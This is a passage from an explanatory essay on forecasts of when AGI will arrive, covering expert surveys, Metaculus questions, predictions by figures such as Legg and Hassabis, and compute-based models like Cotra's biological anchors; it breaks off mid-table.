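This is halfway between the 50% that the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. On a straight line between those points, the year is

2050 + (0.625 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) × 15 ≈ 2057.

By the same method, the experts' chance of AGI by 2040 is only about 22%.

These figures are approximate, partly because the true curve between 2050 and 2065 is probably not straight. A larger problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other. Someone who gave a 45% chance of agreement before 2100 never reaches a 50% chance this century, whatever date they named for the second question. An exact calculation would combine each person's two answers before taking the median, and the resulting year could differ noticeably from 2057.

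The 2023 survey, which gave a date of 2047, and the 2026 panel involved different people and different events, so comparing them doesn't show that experts became more cautious. The panel's definition of AGI requires no physical skill, which makes it easier to meet than HLMI, but most panellists must also agree that AGI has arrived. The 2023 respondents could also assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the panellists had to allow for wars and bans in their 80% figure.

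A question that the institute had also asked in the first wave, nine months earlier, is a better guide to how the panel's opinion moved. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average level expected of AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The averages moved in the same direction as in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much.

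### Forecasting what panellists will say

The institute often asks its panellists to predict the panel's own future opinion, and this led to a dispute in late 2025 over a question from the first wave. Panellists had been given three scenarios for 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for reality. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, for instance that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

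In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who thinks 30% of colleagues will choose the slow scenario should answer "30%" whether they are 99% sure of that figure or only 51% sure. Bouchard compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree either way, so a forecaster should answer 100% if they put the chance of an eruption at 51%, and zero if they put it at 49%.

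Connacher Murphy, an author of the institute's report, replied that asking about the panel's later judgement makes it possible to reward accurate answers to a question with no objective test. Murphy at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, with a note that they concerned the best-matching scenario, but in December 2025 the institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

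Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. The lack of a slower option might have made respondents' answers more optimistic. Murphy replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The complaint about probabilities doesn't apply to the 2026 AGI question. The institute asked for the probability of a yes-or-no event, that more than half of the panel will agree AGI has arrived, so the 80% is a true probability. But the event depends on opinions, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2045 and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years should answer 2050. Agreement could also come years before AGI, since an impressive product might convince a majority too early.

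### The Metaculus questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and can revise a forecast at any time, so its dates follow events more closely than occasional surveys do. Two of its questions have run since 2020. In January of that year the user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier one. Its original title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, did not include the word "weakly", and its introduction cited the expert poll that gave 2040. To count, one system must do all of the following:

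- pass a Turing test of the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, within 100 hours of play

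It must also be able to explain what it is doing, so that developers can't bundle four specialised programs together. Anthony and two AI experts will settle disputed results by majority vote.

Metaculus followed with a harder question in August 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. According to a Manifold market with the same title and copied criteria, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges may send images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. It must also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model.

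The date for the easier question fell quickly. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, then fell to October 2042, and reached January 2026 about a year after that. The median has changed little since: it was October 2027 in late October 2025 and September 2027 in mid-2026.

On the harder question, forecasters in 2020 expected to wait about 50 years. Grace and colleagues give the median as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The question's own record shows that it did not simply keep falling:

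| Number of forecasters so far | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| 1,741 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| About 1,800 (late October 2025) | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| About 1,900 (mid-2026) | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The Metaculus forecast of an even chance by November 2030 doesn't contradict the panel's 2057, because a person could finish any of the Metaculus tests within a few days or weeks. A system could pass them all and still be unable to run a legal case or manage a building project over several months, as the panel's definition would require. Forecasters may also be answering from their own idea of AGI instead of the listed criteria, as survey respondents seem to skip over definitions too.

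### What revisions reveal about a forecaster

Revisions to a forecast of a distant event can be checked before the forecast itself can be scored. A forecaster who uses information well should not be able to predict, on average, which way the next revision will go. Anyone who expects to raise a probability from 30% to 40% next year already has a reason to say 40% today.

This rule concerns the average, and it allows most revisions to go the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2050 a 40% chance. There is a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough next year, which would raise the forecast to 70%. Without a breakthrough it would fall to 30%. The average of the two is

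0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40,

which is today's forecast. In most years this forecaster will make a small cut, and occasionally a large increase. A sudden jump is therefore not a sign of bad forecasting in itself.

The rule applies to probabilities for a fixed year, not to median dates, which drift later whenever time passes without the event. To apply it to the 13-year shift, we can compare the probabilities of HLMI by 2047 in the two surveys. The 2022 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and linear interpolation puts their probability for 2047 at about 33%. The 2023 respondents gave 50%, a rise of about 17 percentage points in fourteen months.

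The 17-point rise in fourteen months was larger than an even pace of revision would produce, but not strange, since information arrives in bursts. A forecast that starts at probability p must end at 1 or 0, and the square of its total change is p(1 − p) on average. If no revision predicts the next, the squares of the individual revisions should add up to the same amount on average. Starting from 33%, this is 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22, spread over the 25 years from 2022 to 2047. An even share for fourteen months is about 0.01, which is the square of a 10-point revision.

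In the fourteen months between the rounds, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, many people signed two letters warning about AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Anyone who learned a great deal in that time should have revised their forecast substantially.

Still, there are reasons to doubt that news about AI's abilities explains the whole shift. The letters and the talk of regulation showed that people were worried, not that the technology had advanced. ChatGPT should have surprised people who publish at machine-learning conferences less than it surprised the public, because OpenAI had described a model of the same family in 2020. Respondents also moved their dates for particular tasks by only a year, which is odd if they had learned something important about the pace of progress.

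The date for automating every occupation is even harder to explain by news. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved later by more than 25 years, from the late 2130s to 2164, while the date for automating every task moved earlier by one year. The same news can hardly have moved two nearly identical forecasts in opposite directions. In 2023 the occupation date then moved earlier by 48 years. Such swings suggest that much of any single shift, including the 13-year one, reflects how unsure respondents are of their answers.

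A run of revisions in one direction would be better evidence of a systematic error than one large jump. The HLMI date moved earlier in 2022 and again in 2023, but two moves would share a direction half the time by chance. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But the methods are less independent than they seem, because the people behind all of them watched the same AI systems appear. The agreement shows that forecasters widely noticed these systems, but not whether they have now revised their dates enough.

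Some observers think forecasters have not used the available information well. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress over an 18-month period. In November 2026, after a new report from the AI evaluator METR led several well-known forecasters to shorten their timelines, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of these changes were overdue. He argued that the AI companies had already described their internal pace of development, so people "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". If Mowshowitz is right, the revisions were predictable, and those forecasters had been using information badly.

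Forecasters can overcorrect if they assume that the next revision will also be towards an earlier date and move further than the latest news seems to justify. The median for Metaculus's harder question had fallen by decades to April 2030, and someone extrapolating the trend would have bet on a still earlier date. Instead, the median rose by more than three years to June 2033, then fell most of the way back.

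## Dated predictions by individuals and company leaders

Founders, executives and well-known researchers publicly predict when human-level AI will arrive. They choose when to speak and what counts as human-level, and they seldom give a probability, so their predictions are harder to combine than survey answers. But unlike most people who answer surveys or use forecasting sites, they are named, so readers can follow one person's predictions for years and see what that person knew and stood to gain each time.

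### A collection of predictions since 1950

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, and the year with a 50% chance for a forecast with probabilities. If someone dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. These rules can give different dates to statements that mean nearly the same thing. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "within about 100 years" can become 50 years while "in about 100 years" stays at 100.

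Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common, but 34 of the 95 dates fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster made the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala considered two popular ideas about how people choose such dates. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007. It holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. The other is that forecasters pick a date near enough to make their work look important but too distant for anyone to check during their careers.

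For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster was likely to live. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would fall in that range, so the data did not support the law. AI Impacts later tested the law by comparing forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people tended to expect AI in their own old age, younger forecasters would predict longer waits, but the correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

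The cluster at about twenty years was real, but Armstrong and Sotala called it only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. It could also have an innocent explanation. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it is still missing after n years is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 ≈ 23.

A forecaster with no self-interest could name a date 23 years ahead in 1970, and again in 1990 and 2010. AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, notes that some reasonable beliefs stay the same over time. However, it also counts an unchanging predicted wait as some evidence against the forecasters, because the world changed over those decades and people who used that information would probably have changed their forecasts.

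### Corrections to the 2012 analysis

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study, that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, came from a misread spreadsheet. The study reported that 34% of 62 expert predictions fell in the range of 16 to 25 years, compared with 39% of 33 non-expert predictions. Katja Grace, who also led the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. Its entry "expert authority" could describe either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace about the mistake, but Sarma and colleagues still cited the finding in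 2026.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. AI Impacts separately cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing survey results, duplicates and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. The last column below comes from this reduced set.

| Group | Wait of 10 to 25 years | Wait of over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
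| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The medians come from small groups of 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, and six people in each of the remaining groups. Still, the fields clearly differ, and AGI researchers expect AI sooner than their colleagues, as they did in the surveys. The data don't show which group is more accurate.

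Armstrong and Sotala also compared the full set with 15 predictions that had already failed. The waits between prediction and predicted date looked alike, so they inferred that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the old ones. But a prediction can have failed by 2012 only if its date came before 2012, so the failed set leaves out most long forecasts. Suppose that forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had all divided evenly between waits of 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the failures would include three groups with 10-year waits, two with 20-year waits and only one with a 30-year wait, even though forecasting habits had not changed. AI Impacts concluded that if the failed predictions really do resemble the full set, forecasting habits must have changed. But when it compared predictions from before and after 2000, the waits were similar.

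All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, or (1/2)⁶. Yet the colleagues whom Donald Michie polled in 1972 gave a middle answer of 50 years. The early reputation for optimism may therefore come from the people who volunteered predictions. AI Impacts found a similar gap in later data, where public statements dated human-level AI about a decade earlier than surveys of comparable people did. In individual comparisons, the public statements ranged from two years later than the surveys to 23 years earlier. Any list of public statements probably leans towards early dates for the same reason.

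### Statements made between 2009 and 2019

Several of the decade's clearest statements came from the three founders of DeepMind, a London company set up in 2010 to build general AI, which Google bought in 2014. Shane Legg published a forecast with probabilities shortly before co-founding the company. Demis Hassabis told an audience of television professionals in 2015 that "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away", as Bell reported in *Will smart machines out-create us?* (2015). Mustafa Suleyman said general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which mistakenly gave him Hassabis's title of CEO.

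Others expected greater advances sooner. Armstrong and Sotala cite J. Storrs Hall's prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a narrower prediction about radiologists, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as missed.

| Made | By | Prediction | Date predicted | Status in December 2026 |
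|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg | "roughly human level AGI" | Most likely 2025, average 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 | Open |
| 2011 | Legg | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Open |
| 2011 | Hall | AI replaces scientists and other thinking professions | 2021 | Missed |
| December 2011 | Legg | "Proto-AGI" with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | Missed, though DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022 |
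| November 2015 | Hassabis | Human-level general AI | "many decades away" | Open, but Hassabis now expects AGI by 2029 |
| 2016 | Hinton | AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |
| December 2016 | Suleyman | General AI | 2036 or later | Correct so far |

The three failed predictions all had deadlines within ten years, and it is too early to judge the cautious ones. Only Legg gave probabilities for human-level AI, so only his forecast can be compared from year to year.

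Two founders of a company created to build AGI gave the most cautious dates in the table. Sceptics outside the companies tended to reject early dates without giving their own. A reader who commented on Legg's 2009 forecast said that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, strongly disagreed with it. The AI fellows whom Oren Etzioni polled in 2016 mostly chose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, an answer nearly as hard to grade as "many decades".

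### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg has named almost the same date since about 2000. He told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed the belief around 2001 after reading a book by Kurzweil. He accepted that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use them, and that the rewards would attract more investment. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. By October 2023 he thought the first step, training on that much data, had happened.

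In December 2009, Legg replaced his single date with a probability distribution. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he put the most likely year for human-level AI at 2025 and the average at 2028, since the chance of arrival in the 2030s pulled the average up. He argued that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. A reader, Carl Shulman, objected that anyone 90% confident of arrival between 2018 and 2036 must explain why equally qualified people disagree. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, but admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

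Two years later he described the forecast as log-normal, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. This is enough to calculate the rest of it. Measured from the start of 2010, the most likely wait was 15 years and the average wait 18. For a log-normal curve,

σ² = (2/3) × ln(18/15) ≈ 0.12, and median = 18 × e^(−σ²/2) ≈ 16.9 years.

Legg's curve therefore gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before the end of 2026. It also gave a chance of under 1% that AGI would arrive after 2050. But when an interviewer asked him in 2011 for the year by which AGI had a 90% chance of arriving, he said 2050, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later. Even after thinking about the question for a decade, Legg gave very different odds for late dates depending on how he expressed them.

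Legg's later statements sound like the same forecast. In 2023 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In December 2025 he gave the same odds for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. That definition closely matches what he meant by AGI in 2023. On 25 November 2026, he provisionally raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

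A forecaster who keeps the same date as it approaches is growing more confident. The last column shows what the 2009 curve would have implied at each point if Legg had learned only that AGI had not yet arrived. Where he said "by 2028", the lower figure is for the start of that year and the higher for its end.

| Date of statement | Legg's stated chance | Chance implied by the 2009 curve |
|---|---|---|
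| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 40% to 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 24% to 35% |
| November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | 14% |

Until 2023 Legg stayed close to his original curve. He has since moved well away from it, so his 65% estimate relies much more on recent progress than on the reasoning from 2001. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, he will deserve credit for the 2009 forecast too, but less than it may seem. A wait of 15 to 18 years was in or near the range that forecasters chose most often, and if enough people always say "about twenty years", some will eventually be right. His reasons are better evidence of skill than his date, because he named data, computing power and scalable algorithms before modern language models existed.

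People may disagree about whether the forecast has come true. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it arrived. Under his proposed test, a system must first pass a broad set of tests of what people can typically do. Teams with full access to the system then spend months looking for an ordinary mental task that it fails, and it passes if they find none. This is stricter than a fixed exam because developers cannot prepare for every task in advance, but someone still has to decide when the teams have searched enough.

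### Demis Hassabis's changing dates

Hassabis has moved much further than Legg. By May 2023 he thought human-level AI could be "just a few years" away, as Bove reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (2023). In March 2025 he gave a longer and more definite range of "five to 10 years", according to Fortune (2025), and he repeated it in December. In May 2026 he told Axios in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he expected AGI around 2030 and considered 2029 possible. By October he had shortened his estimate to two or three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

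| Date of statement | Hassabis's estimate | Implied years |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | "many decades away" | About 2045 or later |
| May 2023 | Possibly "just a few years" | Late 2020s |
| March 2025 | "five to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 |
| December 2025 | Five to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

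Hassabis seldom attaches probabilities to his date ranges, which makes his revisions hard to interpret. "Could be a few years away" is compatible with a 20% chance, while "two to three years" sounds like a best guess. In one interview, according to the newsletter The AI Corner, he did put the chance of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50%.

Hassabis describes a steadier record. In 2026 he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years and said his view had not changed since 2010, when Legg predicted that it would take 20 years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as saying "we're pretty much on track". This contradicts his 2015 lecture, which put AGI many decades away, when 2030 was only 15 years off. Either he privately expected AGI sooner than he said in public, or he now misremembers what he predicted. A forecaster's own account of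 past predictions is therefore a poor substitute for the dated originals.

Hassabis also sets a higher standard than Legg. He has said that an AGI should be able to invent scientific hypotheses, such as deriving relativity from what Einstein knew then. Legg would call that "full AGI", which he expected three to six years after the minimal kind, or roughly 2031 to 2034. On similar definitions, then, Hassabis, who said "many decades" in 2015, now expects AGI sooner than Legg, who has said 2028 all along.

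### Recent predictions that have come due

Executives have made many shorter-term predictions since 2023, and the dates for many of them have passed. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026 and counted one success, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Hinton's prediction and those by Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, also found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. She warned of a selection effect, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking progress.

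Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he predicted digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, that year or "next year for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no system meets that definition. Other predictions remain open. Amodei expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Altman expected AGI during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

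Marking predictions as hits or misses does not show how late the misses were. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and jessicata marked the prediction false. In September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code at Anthropic itself, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Amodei's prediction was a clear miss, but a prediction of 2030 would have been further off.

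This fits Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Outside experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred. If Hassabis's two to three years also became one to three times as long, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. There is no evidence that the ratio holds over such a long period or for such a vague event.

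Sceptics also have a mixed record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a forecast about mathematics that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". But Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

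### Incentives and inside knowledge

Executives have reasons to name early dates, since a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and recruit more easily. One reader commenting on Todd's article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that executives' intelligence cannot outweigh "the sheer weight of incentives", and that their statements are weak evidence when plenty of outside experts are available. Hassabis has acknowledged a non-financial motive for some of his urgent language, which was to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously.

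The opposing argument is that executives know more than outsiders, because they see systems before release and know which research is working. An outsider who ignores them may be ignoring the best information available.

Forecasters can also have incentives to give late dates. Legg wrote in 2009 that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". Hassabis was reassuring an audience worried about its jobs when he said "many decades". DeepMind already stood to gain from excitement about AGI in 2015, so commercial interest alone does not explain why he now gives a much earlier date.

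A third possibility is that people who already expect AGI soon are the ones who start AGI companies. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that such selection may bias experts' dates by decades. Legg, for example, settled on his date about ten years before he co-founded DeepMind, so neither the company's interests nor its unreleased systems can have produced it.

Short-range accuracy is the best available evidence of whether executives' predictions reflect inside knowledge or incentives. Todd's comparison suggests that executives were not only advertising, since their near-term errors were small and outsiders' were larger. But outsiders can sometimes forecast well without inside access. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey were close to the actual 2025 results on most of the benchmarks it checked.

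If executives base their forecasts on unreleased systems, they should shorten their dates first, and outsiders should follow once those systems become public. In December 2025 Hassabis was still saying five to ten years. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their expectations of AI's impact. Independent forecasters at the AI Futures Project also revised their forecasts in 2026, using published measurements of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete was doubling. There is therefore no clear evidence that Hassabis shortened his dates before people who had only public information.

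The disagreement is also too large for early access to unreleased models to explain by itself. In 2025 most of the expert panel's forecasts fell "far short" of company leaders' warnings, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and in 2026 the panel's median year for AGI was 2050. If unreleased models are a year ahead of public ones, seeing them early should move a forecast by about a year, but Hassabis and the panel are two decades apart. Most of that gap must come from different definitions of AGI or different views of what remains to be solved, and outsiders can examine both as well as executives can.

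Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, said in October 2025 that AGI was "still a decade away" (Willison, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, 2025). His later date could reflect freedom from a company's interests or the loss of access to its newest systems. A stronger test would use forecasts that employees write privately before a model's release and publish afterwards. Incentives would be the likelier explanation if these private dates were much later than the same people's public ones, and inside knowledge would be likelier if the two matched and proved more accurate than outsiders' forecasts.

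## Forecasts from computing power

Shane Legg based his date on the growth of computing power, following an argument he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. To make this kind of forecast, the forecaster estimates how much computing power human-level intelligence needs, projects how quickly the available computing power will grow, and finds the year when there will be enough. Anyone can later check each input to the calculation separately, whereas survey respondents seldom explain their dates.

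### Matching the speed of the brain

The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed from the retina, whose job engineers understood fairly well. In the late 1990s he reckoned that a retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

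1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its speed at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec had used a lower figure, 10¹³ operations per second, and expected a supercomputer to reach it by 2010. By 1999 he had moved his date for human-level machines to about 2040. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ FLOP per second in 2002, eight years early, but nobody had a program that would make it think.

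Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that speed by about 2020. His forecast for human-level AI was 2029, which allowed researchers time to work out and copy the brain's methods. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029.

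Computing power did not become as cheap as Kurzweil expected. A graphics card that sold for about $700 in 2020 performed roughly 3 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than he had forecast. His 2029 date for human-level AI could still prove right, and it is close to what Legg and Demis Hassabis now expect. However, the systems that make it look plausible were developed largely without copying the brain.

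In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith published a long review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, that each passes 0.1 to 1 signal a second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was enough to match what the brain does, which is far less than Markram wanted for a detailed biological simulation. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

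A supercomputer first reached 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 2008, and by 2022 a single AI chip could do about as much at low precision. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed is right, suitable hardware has existed for 18 years. He warned that the right software might be very hard to create, and a forecast based on the brain's speed doesn't account for that.

### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included the software problem in the calculation. Modern AI systems get their abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts a network's settings using a huge number of examples. Her 2020 draft report, known as "biological anchors" or "bio anchors", therefore estimated the total computation needed for training. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced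 language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Nobody knew how much training a human-level system would need, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
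| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, for tasks of hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, for tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many settings as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

Training on longer tasks takes more computation because a network learns from feedback on how well it did. If the feedback takes a thousand times longer to arrive, training takes about a thousand times more computation. The evolution anchor is the largest. Cotra put it at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, although *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 audit of the model on Astral Codex Ten, gives 10⁴⁵.

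Each anchor was a probability distribution over the computing power that training might require, and Cotra used the weights to combine them into one. She then projected the largest training run that anyone could afford in each future year. The probability of "transformative AI" by a given year was the share of the combined distribution that lay below that year's largest affordable run, and it reached 50% in about 2050. Transformative AI meant AI with an effect on the economy comparable to the industrial revolution, but most later writers treat the date as a forecast of AGI.

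The affordable amount depended on three trends:

- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of American GDP.
- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms would make each FLOP about 30% more useful every year.

Combining these trends gives growth in effective compute, which Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines as a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the waiting time is

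years = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly growth).

Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP and 10²³ FLOP are available in 2020, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. If the available amount grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years, or in 2032.

The full model is more complex because growth can't stay constant. The 10.7-fold figure includes 3.6-fold annual growth in raw computing power, which over twelve years would make training runs nearly five million times larger. At Cotra's rate, cheaper hardware would account for only about 28-fold of that growth. Unless runs also became much longer, spending would have to grow more than 100,000-fold, from the few million dollars that GPT-3 cost to over half a trillion. It would reach Cotra's spending limit before then.

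The formula also shows that errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in the computing requirement. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and by one year at the faster. Even the four orders of magnitude between the ends of Carlsmith's range move it by only about seven years at the slower rate. An error in the growth rate affects every year of the wait, and in this example it moves the date by a decade.

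### How the inputs turned out

Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023. He argued that AI would start to speed up AI research before it could do everything. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his summary, explains that counting this labour brings the date forward. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times more effective compute to train than AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. Without any help from AI, crossing that gap would take about seven years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and just under four if it grew 10.7-fold. His changes moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

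In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against figures from the research group Epoch AI for the years since 2020, and Alexander applied the results to Cotra's model as well. Both models were close on spending and hardware prices, so Cotra had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. Both were badly wrong about algorithms, and they made a smaller error by not allowing for longer training runs.

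| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
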